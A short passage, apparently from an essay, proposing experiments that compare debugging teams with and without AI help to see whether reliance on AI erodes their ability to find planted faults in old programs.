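Researchers could start some of these tests now. They could plant the same fault in two copies of an old program and give one copy to each of two teams, only one of which may use AI. Once both teams had found the fault, the researchers would take the AI away, plant a different fault and see which team found it first. Testing whether cautious firms fall behind would take years and require companies to reveal how much of their own code they understand.
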